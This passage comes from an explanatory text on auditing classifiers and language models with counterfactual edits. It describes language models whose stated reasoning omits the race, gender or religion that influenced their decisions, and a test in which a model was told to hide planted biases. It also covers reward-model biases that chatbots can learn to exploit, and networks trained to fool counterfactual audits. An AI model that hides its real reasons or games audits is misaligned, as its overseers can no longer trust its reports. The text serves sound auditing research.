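2. Predict which new inputs the model will get wrong.
3. Remove the feature from some new inputs and add it to others, changing nothing else.
4. Compare the model's output for each input before and after the edit.

The first step is easy for the lender because the form has a box for employment. It is harder for text. For example, "reviews with a negation" leaves it unclear whether "hardly" counts. Listing the words, as in "reviews that contain *not*, *no* or *never*", removes that ambiguity.

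For the second step, the auditor looks for inputs on which the suspected rule gives the wrong answer, in this case creditworthy self-employed applicants. She predicts that the model will reject them more often than creditworthy salaried applicants with similar finances. Self-employed defaulters don't help test this, because rejecting them is correct whatever the model's reason. She should also write down in advance which result would count against her prediction, such as a gap in rejection rates of less than five percentage points.

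The edits then show whether employment itself makes the difference. Let k be the suspect label, the one towards which the feature seems to push the model. If x<sub>j</sub> is an input with the feature and x'<sub>j</sub> is the same input without it, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta p_j = p(k \mid x'_j) - p(k \mid x_j)$$

For the lender, k is "reject". If changing an application to "salaried" lowers the probability of rejection from 0.70 to 0.45, the effect is −0.25. The auditor averages this effect over many applications. She compares each application only with its own changed version, so differences in income or debt between applicants can't distort the result.

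Removing a feature and adding it test different things. An applicant with heavy debts and a short credit history may be rejected whatever her employment, so removing "self-employed" from her application has little effect on the decision. Adding it to a borderline salaried application may still cause a rejection.

### How UNMASK finds candidate rules

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a method of the same name that automates this kind of test for text classifiers. The method starts from training examples without labels, not from errors. The main task is natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The classifiers are BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model from 2019, both trained further on a large dataset called MNLI. They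 are old, but earlier research had established which shortcuts each of them uses, so Ravuru and Srivastava could compare their results with known answers.

They draw 5,000 training examples and show them to GPT-4o in batches of 40. For each batch, GPT-4o proposes up to five surface patterns and writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One line, for instance, returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each line of code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. Merging duplicates then reduces the 625 candidate patterns to 172.

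The conditions have to be written as code because language models are less reliable at detecting features. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked Qwen3-32B whether certain features were present in a text, its answers matched a program's 94% of the time. The match rate fell to 85% for features that combined two conditions or included a negation. Two of Google's Gemini models did worse.

The next step is to search for associations between the conditions and the labels. A program randomly assigns 70% of the examples to discovery and the rest to replication. With 172 conditions and three labels, there are 516 combinations to test. The strength of each association is measured by an odds ratio, the odds of the label when the condition is met divided by the odds when it is not. For negation words and "contradiction", the odds ratio is 2.86. About 53% of the examples with a negation word in the hypothesis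 were contradictions, compared with about 28% of those without one.

To allow for so many tests, Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha$$

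and accepts everything up to that rank. They set α to 0.05, and the largest p-value that passed was about 0.004. Bonferroni would have required less than 0.0001.

An association must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and be significant again in the replication data. This is a fair check because GPT-4o was never given the labels and so couldn't fit its conditions to them. Ravuru and Srivastava then rank the remaining associations by odds ratio, by how often the feature occurs with the label, and by how well it predicts the label, and keep the top ten. So far, the results cover only MNLI and don't involve BERT or RoBERTa.

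### From the dataset to the model

The first test of the models uses examples in which the feature is present but the true label contradicts it, such as a neutral pair with "never" in the hypothesis. The screen calculates how often the model still predicts the suspect label,

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = k \mid \text{feature present},\; y \neq k)$$

and compares this with the rate when the feature is absent. Every such prediction is an error, so this is the part of UNMASK that comes closest to an audit of errors. But all ten features passed for both models, so the screen excluded nothing. A higher error rate is also weak evidence of reliance, because sentences with negations may simply be harder.

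Better evidence comes from the edits, in which GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the feature while keeping the right answer the same. A program checks that the feature is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the edited pair without seeing the original label, and the edit passes only if the two labels agree. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. A feature counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the probability of the suspect label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is significant at the 1% level.

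By this standard, Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and got the same result in three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the ten features. The changes in probability are in percentage points and appear to be for BERT.

| Feature | Suspect label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean change | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
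| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
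| Opposite absolutes, such as "everything" words against "nothing" words | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "All", "always" or "every" in premise, "no", "none" or "never" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The feature in the last row has the highest odds ratio of all ten, yet neither model passed the test for it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this feature is a poor example. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than for some confirmed features, and the result fell short of significance with only 27 pairs. By the paper's own estimate, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The effect was 0.316 standard deviations, so an 80% chance of reaching the 1% level would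 take about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.58 + 0.84}{0.316}\right)^2 \approx 117$$

pairs. Besides, most sentence pairs with this feature also have the opposite absolutes in the row above, which the test did confirm for BERT. The right conclusion is that the test was too small to tell.

### Whether the edits changed only the feature

A drop in probability is evidence of a shortcut only if the edits did not change the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the label (45 of 50 for MNLI and 49 of 50 for a second dataset of online comments). The five MNLI failures were borderline, such as replacing "never" with "rarely", but softening a contradiction should make a good classifier less confident in the contradiction label. If one edit in ten lowered the probability by 60 points for this legitimate reason, the average would fall by 6 points, nearly as much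 as some of the confirmed effects.

RoBERTa's results suggest that BERT's probabilities did not change because of a real change in meaning. Both models received the same edited sentences, and for three of the features that BERT uses, RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than three points on average. RoBERTa is the more accurate model, so a real change in meaning should have changed its probabilities at least as much as BERT's.

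The edited sentences came from the models' own training data, and any rewording might make a model less confident in an answer it had memorised. An auditor can avoid this problem by starting from inputs outside the training data. She should also compare the results with those of control edits, which reword a similar amount of text but leave the feature in place.

Code that searches for listed words can also miss a negation. In the paper's worked example, the premise is about temples in Nepal that take the pagoda form, and the original hypothesis denies this with "neither" and "no one". GPT-4o changed the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot" use this form. "Cannot" isn't among the 21 negation words, so the program recorded the negation as removed, although the sentence is still negative. If a model responds to negation in general, edits like this will make its reliance on negation look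 smaller than it is.

### Effects on probability and effects on errors

To find out how many mistakes a rule causes, one needs a test set on which the rule gives the wrong answer, because an average change in probability does not show this. HANS, a dataset from 2019, is such a test set for word overlap. It includes pairs like "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", which share all their words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

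On the HANS examples with overlapping words but no entailment, BERT was right only 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. Yet UNMASK had confirmed all three of its overlap features for both models, with similarly strong statistical evidence. The edits correctly showed that both models respond to overlap, but not how often this leads to errors on such examples, which was about nine times in ten for BERT and one in five for RoBERTa. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT with a method that uses the confirmed features, its score on the whole of HANS rose from 52% to 65%. Like the repair of image classifiers with CFKD, this improvement is further evidence that the features had caused errors.

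They also tested BERT on two sets of film reviews, where the candidate features were words like "excellent" and "stupid". Their odds ratios averaged around five. Five features in one dataset and eight in the other were common enough to test, and none passed. Removing them changed the probabilities by an average of 0.3 points in the first dataset and 0.7 in the second.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. But the result doesn't show that BERT ignores the word "excellent". The edited review has to remain positive, so it still contains other praise that BERT can use to classify it correctly. The test could miss a shortcut in the same way if an input contained several versions of it. Adding the word to neutral sentences would be a useful second test. The experiment also used only one model and one training run.

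In the online comments, which the classifiers had to label as toxic or harmless, all ten features passed the test for both models. Most of them were words for religious, ethnic or sexual groups, and removing these lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. Removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest drop, 67 points. The test measures how much a model relies on a feature, so a person still has to judge that an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic and the name of a religion is not.

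UNMASK normally removes all the suspect features in a text at once. Suppose a comment contains an insult and an exclamation, and removing both lowers the probability by 50 points. UNMASK then credits each feature with the full 50 points, even if the exclamation contributed nothing. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one feature at a time, exclamations and similar words no longer passed the test for BERT. An auditor who wants to know what to repair should always test each feature separately.

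UNMASK can find only shortcuts that can be written as a line of code. A condition can count words or compare lengths, but it can't detect sarcasm or a topic that people describe in many different ways.

### Prompts that differ in one detail

Companies also use large language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview a candidate. The auditor can run an intervention test on these models by changing one detail of the prompt and comparing the answers.

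Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested several models from 2024 and 2025 for race and gender bias, using 111 real résumés. They gave each résumé names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked the models whether to offer an interview. The prompts also warned against discrimination. With short, simple prompts, the interview rates hardly differed between groups.

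The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These additions produced differences of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For one model, Mistral Small, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap that the company description had caused, but the gap returned when the prompt included the top-10% instruction. A finding of no effect therefore applies only to prompts like the ones tested, so an auditor should copy the real prompts as closely as possible.

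In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks left out the names and signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models again favoured candidates from the Black colleges, but a college also signals prestige and region, so the edit changed more than the signal of race.

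To separate these influences, they first used a different, artificial dataset to find the directions in the models' activations that correspond to race and gender. They then shifted every activation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. This removed most of the gap between the colleges, which suggests that the models had mainly responded to race. The method requires access to a model's internals, so they could use it only on open models.

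### Searching for influences nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance, whereas Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model propose what to test. They gave seven models three tasks: choosing candidates for interviews, approving loans and admitting students. For each task, they showed the proposing model 30 inputs without the decisions, and it suggested concepts that might affect the decisions, along with instructions for adding and removing each one. A second model discarded 42% of the concepts because the edits would also have changed something else.

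For every remaining concept, they compared two versions of each input, one with the concept and one without. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some pairs will differ by chance. These chance differences should go equally often in both directions, and McNemar's test checks whether they do. If b inputs get a "yes" only with the concept and c only without it, the test statistic is

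$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Pairs with identical decisions don't count. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loans when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. With 2,500 applications, changes in favour of the minority religion must have outnumbered changes against it by about 93. The reported p-value of about one in a million implies that the decision changed in roughly 350 pairs, about 220 in favour and 130 against. An auditor who looked at only a few of these pairs could easily have concluded the opposite.

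The search found influences that earlier studies had not covered. Three of the models approved more loans when the applicant seemed proficient in English, and two favoured a formal tone. One model favoured Spanish-speaking candidates for a job that didn't require Spanish. The method also found the race and gender effects that Karvonen and Marks had reported, though in hiring they were only 3 to 5 points. Across six of the models and all three tasks, every reported gender effect favoured women and every reported race effect favoured minorities.

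Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by telling one model to favour or penalise certain concepts and not to mention this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 planted biases and identified the direction of all 34 correctly. When they repeated the loan test with five random seeds, it found a gender effect in all five runs and an effect of English proficiency in four, so a single run can miss a real influence. The method will also miss any influence that the language model doesn't propose, and a language model that is shown only inputs can't use the errors to decide what to propose.

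The results tables deliberately leave out many effects. Arcuschin and colleagues were interested in biases that models don't mention, so they dropped a concept if the model cited it in more than 30% of the relevant answers. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographic details, and it had no unmentioned biases in the admissions task. Those details may still have affected its decisions, so someone auditing for faults should also keep the effects that the model mentions.

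### Do the stated reasons match the measured influences?

The evidence so far suggests that an auditor who read a language model's explanations of many wrong answers and counted the reasons would miss a good deal, because models don't always report their reasons accurately. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. In the loan example, only 12% of the responses where Claude's decision had changed cited religion.

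Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure the agreement more systematically. For each concept C in a question x, such as a person's age, a language model writes versions of the question with other values c' or with the concept removed. The causal effect of the concept is the average difference between the model's answers to the edited and original questions:

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

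Here ℂ' is the set of alternative values, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D<sub>KL</sub> is zero if the two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A second number is how often the model's explanations cite the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answer most.

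They sampled 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, regardless of whether the models had answered them correctly. Each model answered every version of a question 50 times. The table gives the average scores with their 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
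| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, all of which have since had successors. The individual questions are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept did. Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

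A question that tests for stereotypes describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o nearly always answered that this can't be determined, and explained that the description was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The researchers think safety training had taught the models to avoid choosing when a question mentions a social group. If so, the explanation was inaccurate, but the influence of the wealth information was fairly harmless.

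GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question even though wealth considerably affected its answers and only 2% of its explanations mentioned it. The score was high because the explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect. A model can therefore seem fairly faithful even when its explanations omit the influence an auditor is looking for.

One can also start with a model's stated reason for an answer and test whether it is true. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, asked five models questions about images and then asked which visual feature had led to each answer. They used an image editor to change that feature and asked the model again. For example, a model might answer that a man is a doctor because of his stethoscope. If the editor replaces the stethoscope with headphones and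 the model gives the same answer and reason, the explanation fails the test.

The test gives one point if another language model judges that both the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited image, and zero otherwise. Over 120 hand-picked examples, the averages ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.66 or 0.67, depending on the image editor, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, but only 0.56 or 0.58 when Qwen3-235B was. The judge also chose which features to edit, so the difference may come from the judging or from the choice of edits. A model can also fail the test for a good reason. For example, a man in a white coat in a hospital may well be a doctor even after the stethoscope is edited out.

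This test finds reasons that a model gives but doesn't depend on, while the method of Arcuschin and colleagues finds influences that a model doesn't mention. An auditor who uses explanations needs both. A reason that recurs across many wrong answers is worth testing with an intervention, but a factor's absence from the explanations is not evidence that the model ignores it.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses. It is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, and developers then train the chatbot to get high scores. If the reward model gives extra points for a superficial attribute, such as length, the chatbot may learn to write responses with that attribute. The paired measurement here is the change in score when an editor adds or removes one attribute of a response without changing its content.

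*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies this idea to 50 sampled pairs of responses scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The method proposes reasons for each preference, filters them with counterfactuals and merges similar ones. Six possible biases remained, including preferences for redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and uncertainty expressed in numbers. To correct such biases, the researchers had GPT-4o add the suspected attribute to the worse response in a pair, then trained the reward model to still score the better one higher. Because the study sampled only 50 pairs and used one reward model, the six biases are best treated as hypotheses for a larger test.

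A bias found in one reward model may not carry over to others. *BiasReducer* (2026) compares edits to different attributes of responses across five reward models and several datasets. The most useful edits varied with both the model and the dataset, and choosing attributes separately for each dataset worked better than using one fixed edit. An auditor who has found a bias in one reward model should therefore repeat the test on another before assuming that it has the same bias.

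Associations in the preference data are even weaker evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first half of UNMASK on RewardBench 2, a collection of responses for testing reward models. Among responses to the safety questions, those with an apology were much more likely to be preferred, and in another part of the collection, responses of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected. But they didn't test any reward models, so these results don't show that any reward model rewards apologies or penalises length. An apology may also just mean that the chatbot rightly refused a harmful request.

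### Returning to the errors

None of these studies starts with a model's errors. UNMASK starts with training examples and uses errors only in its screen. Karvonen and Marks used all their résumés, and Arcuschin and colleagues sampled from all the applications. The studies of explanations used questions that researchers had sampled or picked by hand, and *RewardExplainer* used a sample of scored responses. These studies can show that a feature affects a model's output, but not what share of the model's mistakes the feature explains.

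Hiring records often don't show what the right decision was, so the auditor can't list the errors. Pairs of edited inputs are a partial substitute. If two résumés differ only in the name, and the employer's rules say that names don't count, but the decisions differ, then at least one must be wrong, though the auditor can't tell which.

When questions have known answers, as in medical exams, an audit could start from the model's errors. Suppose a language model gets 100 of 500 questions wrong, and removing the patient's age seems to correct many of these. The auditor should first ask the same 100 questions again unedited, because some answers will be right by chance on a second attempt. If 8 are right when the questions are unedited and 20 are right when the age is removed, the edit accounts for about 12 corrections. She would then predict a similar result for 500 new questions and test that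 prediction, again using unedited repeats as a control.

She should also remove the age from the questions that the model answered correctly. If, after subtracting the changes expected by chance in each group, removing the age corrects 12 wrong answers but spoils 15 right ones, then the model relies on age, and relying on it causes some of its errors. But it also prevents slightly more errors than it causes, so training the model to ignore age would probably make its answers worse.

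## How far explanations of single cases can support claims about the whole model

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proves that a single counterfactual is enough to establish whether a linear classifier uses a feature at all. Most models in use are more complicated, and for them, whether one is enough depends on the shape of the decision boundary and on which cases the auditor explains.

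### One counterfactual for a linear model

*XAudit* considers a company that keeps its model secret but answers an auditor's queries. The auditor sends an input, and the company returns the prediction with an explanation. She wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, which means that at least one pair of inputs differs only in that feature but gets different predictions.

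A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds a constant b, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. Let s = w·x + b be the score of a rejected applicant x, where w is the list of weights and s is negative. A change δ brings her to the decision boundary if w·δ = −s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|s| = |w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\| \, \|\delta\|$$

so δ has a length of at least |s|/‖w‖. It can be that short only if it is parallel to w, so the shortest change is

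$$\delta^* = -\frac{s}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

The nearest counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If it leaves a feature unchanged, that feature has a weight of zero and does not affect the model's output for any input.

Suppose the hypothetical lender used a linear model with weights of 3 for income, −4 for debts and 0 for length of credit history, all on rescaled columns. For an applicant with a score of −5, the shortest change that raises the score to 0 is 5/25 × (3, −4, 0) = (0.6, −0.8, 0). The auditor can correctly conclude from this one applicant that the model never uses credit history.

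The proof requires the ordinary straight-line distance. If the search instead minimises the sum of the absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues did to get sparse explanations, the smallest change that works is to lower debts by 1.25 and change nothing else, even though income has a weight of 3. The proof also assumes that every feature can change by any amount. A search that allows only real categories may therefore leave employment unchanged even though the model uses it.

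Without explanations, the auditor can still draw random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature and run the model on both inputs in each pair. If the predictions differ in a share ε of all possible pairs, the probability that none of n random pairs has different predictions is (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For ε = 1%, she needs 299 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding the sensitivity. If only one pair in 10,000 has different predictions, she needs about 30,000. Yadav and colleagues use this method as their baseline. Its advantage is that it works for any model.

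Decision trees are another fairly favourable case. A tree classifies an input through a series of questions about its features, and Yadav and colleagues used that series as the explanation. On a tree with 1,030 nodes that predicts credit card default, their auditor needed 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used the customer's sex, compared with 905 for random testing. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) proves that a series of optimal counterfactuals is enough to exactly reconstruct a decision tree or a model that combines several trees.

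### Boundaries with bends and corners

Suppose the lender's model approves applicants under 50 if they earn at least €30,000, and older applicants if their debts are at most €10,000. The auditor explains the rejections of 200 people in their thirties. All 200 counterfactuals raise income and leave debts unchanged. They are valid and are the nearest counterfactuals, but if she treated the model as linear, she would wrongly conclude that it ignores debts. Explaining the rejection of a single 60-year-old would correct her mistake, because that counterfactual would lower debts, but explaining another thousand rejections of people in their thirties would not.

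*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) describes the geometry for curved boundaries. A ball growing around the original input first touches the decision boundary at the nearest counterfactual. If the boundary is smooth there, it shares a tangent plane with the ball, and the line from the original input to the counterfactual meets that plane at a right angle. The counterfactual therefore gives the direction of the boundary at one point. In a linear model that direction is the same everywhere, but a curved boundary may have a different direction near the next applicant.

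An auditor could try to piece the boundary together from many tangent planes. Dissanayake and Dutta calculate how well this works if the approved region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, and its boundary is smooth. With d features and nearest counterfactuals for n random inputs, the share of inputs that the reconstruction gets wrong is on the order of

$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

To halve the error at this rate, the auditor has to multiply the number of counterfactuals by 2<sup>(d−1)/2</sup>, which is 2 for 3 features and 1,024 for 21. The error fell faster than this in the experiments with spherical boundaries. The formula also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over every possible combination of values, but real applications cluster, so it is a poor guide to the exact number an audit would need.

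Many neural networks have boundaries made of flat pieces that meet at angles, like the two rules above. One nearest counterfactual on each piece is then enough. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the boundary into k small flat pieces and let v be the smallest share of inputs whose nearest counterfactual falls on any one of them. The probability that n random inputs reveal the whole boundary is at least

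$$1 - k(1 - v)^n$$

If a model has 50 pieces and each counterfactual has at least a 1% chance of landing in any given piece, about 690 counterfactuals give at least a 95% chance of reaching every piece. If the smallest chance is 0.01%, it takes about 69,000. For a real network, the auditor knows neither the number of pieces nor the smallest chance, so she can't tell when she has enough counterfactuals.

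An analyst who explains only errors is not sampling from all inputs. Some parts of the model's decision boundary may have no errors near them, and her counterfactuals will not reveal those parts, no matter how many errors she explains. This problem is separate from sampling error and from the tendency of counterfactuals to change when the model is retrained.

### Explanations from a company that nobody trusts

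The discussion so far has assumed that the explanations are accurate. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether outsiders can detect when a company's explanations are made up. The outsiders, a regulator or a group of users, pool the data, predictions and explanations for a random sample of people. They cannot run the model on inputs of their own choosing.

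An explanation here has two parts, a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. For example, a lender might explain a rejection by saying that it rejects everyone with an income between €18,000 and €24,000 and debts between €5,000 and €9,000. The explanation is bad if the rule disagrees with the model for more than a chosen share γ of the people in the region. The auditor has to estimate what share of explanations are bad.

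To check one explanation, the auditor needs other people from the sample who fall within its region. Whether she can find them depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any of the regions contains. Suppose the sample has 10,000 people. If a region contains one person in 1,000, about ten people from the sample will be in it, and she can compare their predictions with the rule. If a region contains one person in a million, the sample will almost certainly include nobody in it except the person who received the explanation, so she could not tell if the company had made up the rule.

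The paper turns this into two bounds. Let ε<sub>1</sub> be the relative error that the auditor tolerates in the threshold γ, ε<sub>2</sub> the error she tolerates in the estimated share, and ε the larger of the two. For every auditing method there is some model and some set of explanations for which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the sample is no larger than

$$n = \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\, \lambda^{1 - c_1 \varepsilon}}$$

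where c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> are constants. In the other direction, a method exists that succeeds with high probability once the sample size reaches the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\, \gamma^2 \varepsilon_1^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This method splits the sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations given to the other. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ, so regions a thousand times smaller require about a thousand times more people. The lower bound concerns the worst case, and many real explanations may be easier to check.

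The share of the data that a local explanation covers tends to shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. If a region contains half the population on each of 20 unrelated features, it contains only about one person in a million on all 20 together. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also construct an example in which the regions have to be small. The data lie on three nested spheres, and the model assigns the middle one to one class and the other two to another. Suppose an explanation gives a linear rule that applies within a ball around a point on the outer sphere. A large ball takes in parts of several curved surfaces, which no flat boundary can separate. The rule is therefore wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, unless the ball contains at most 3<sup>1−d</sup> of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 21 features, that is about one case in 3.5 billion.

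These results cover Anchors, gradient-based methods and LIME. Anchors, which gives a range of values within which the prediction stays the same, meets the definition directly. Gradient-based methods and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, meet it as linear rules that hold close to the input. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, does not meet it because it defines no region. The paper's examples do not include counterfactuals, and an ordinary counterfactual does not describe a whole region.

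### What an auditor can check about her own counterfactuals

The lender's auditor is in a better position than the outsiders in that study because she generates the counterfactuals herself and can run the model on any input. She needs only one query to check whether a counterfactual is valid. The lower bound does not apply to her, because it holds only for auditors who can look at nothing but a random sample.

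She can't as easily check that a counterfactual is the nearest one. She would have to show that the model gives the same prediction for every input closer to the original, which means throughout a ball around it. Yadav and colleagues point out that this can be computationally hard for some kinds of model, and suggest drawing random points inside the ball. If the model gives the other prediction for one of them, that point becomes the new counterfactual and the search continues in a smaller ball. But if the closer counterfactuals occupy a tiny part of the ball, random points will probably miss them, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the counterfactual is the nearest.

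Whether a counterfactual must be the nearest one depends on the claim it supports. "Changing her employment would have got this application approved" requires only a valid counterfactual, as does measuring the share of cases that a fixed change would flip. Inferring that an unchanged feature has no weight requires the nearest one, even in a linear model. Comparing how far two groups are from approval also requires the nearest counterfactuals, because a search that stops too early in one group will make that group look farther from approval than it is.

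The auditor also needs to be sure that she is querying the right model. Yadav and colleagues note that if a company answers all the queries from a different model, no query can reveal the substitution. To prevent this, the company gives the model to a trusted third party, who answers the auditor's queries.

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that counterfactuals can mislead an auditor even when they are reported accurately and come from the model being audited. Many search methods start at the original input and make small improvements until no small step helps, so they can stop at a valid counterfactual when a much closer one exists elsewhere. The researchers trained neural networks to exploit this. The searches found counterfactuals at similar distances for two groups, which made the models look fair, but they missed much closer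 counterfactuals for members of one group. Most of these networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, so testing their accuracy would not have raised suspicion.

The result is limited to neural networks and searches that proceed by small improvements, and the model's owner has to know which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues found that the manipulation worked less well if the search started from a slightly randomised input, if it could change fewer features, or if the model was smaller. Randomising the start and shrinking the model also lowered accuracy in their tests. They call for methods that guarantee finding the best counterfactual, which would remove this weakness.

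An auditor needs to leave every feature free, but she can run several different searches from several starting points. The test in which she changes every form to "salaried" is also safe from this manipulation because it involves no search, but it only works if she thinks of the right change.

### Faults that an audit of errors cannot see

An audit that starts from errors can miss a fault that produces no errors in the test data. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by the snow around them, and every dog in the test photographs is standing in snow. The classifier then gets all the dogs right, and the auditor has no errors to explain. If 20 of 1,000 dogs are on grass, it may get most of those 20 wrong, which gives the auditor a few errors to explain. The more closely the shortcut matches the right answer in the test data, the fewer errors it causes there. The match is often close because test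 data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlations.

The auditor can also look for shortcuts by explaining correct predictions. For each one, she searches for the smallest change that makes the model wrong without changing the right answer. If the model stops recognizing many dogs when the snow is removed from their pictures, it relies on snow, whatever its error rate. Random pairs can also reveal what the model relies on regardless of its error rate, because they don't require labels. If two loan applications differ only in employment and get different predictions, the model is sensitive to employment, even if nobody knows who would have repaid.

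Explaining every case in the data, including those the model gets right, may not be enough to support a claim about the whole model. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove this for SHAP in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Researchers often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is close to zero. The paper constructs a function of two features, with data that all lie on a ring. The SHAP value of one feature is zero at every point of the ring, although the function clearly depends on that feature.

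This is possible because SHAP calculates a feature's share by combining values from different cases. Some combinations lie off the ring, where there are no data, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the function's values there so that the effects cancel out. They needed an optimisation program to find such a function, so the example shows that the failure can happen but not that it is common.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, which creates combinations of feature values that no real case has. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for all such combinations, the function does not depend on that feature for any of them. A small average SHAP value shows only that discarding the feature has little effect, provided SHAP is also calculated from the shuffled data.

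An auditor could use the same idea for counterfactuals, although the proof covers only SHAP. She would shuffle the columns of the loan data and then switch each artificial applicant's employment. This could reveal, for instance, that the model treats self-employed people with long credit histories differently, even if the data contain nobody like that. But shuffling only rearranges existing values. If the lender has no records of anyone over 50, the shuffled data won't either, and she still won't find the rule about debts in the earlier example. Shuffling also produces impossible applicants, such as 23-year-olds with twenty years of credit history, and a fault that affects only them may not matter.

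A fault may also cause many errors and still go unnoticed because the auditor has no name for the change that would correct them. This can happen even with tables, where every column has a name. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 60 people because their debts exceed 40% of their income. Someone with debts of €22,000 and an income of €50,000 could get approval by reducing the debts by €2,000 or by earning €5,000 more. The search may return lower debts for 35 applicants and higher income for 25. An auditor who counts how often each column changes will then report two fairly common changes and may suspect two faults, although a single rule about the ratio caused all 60 errors.

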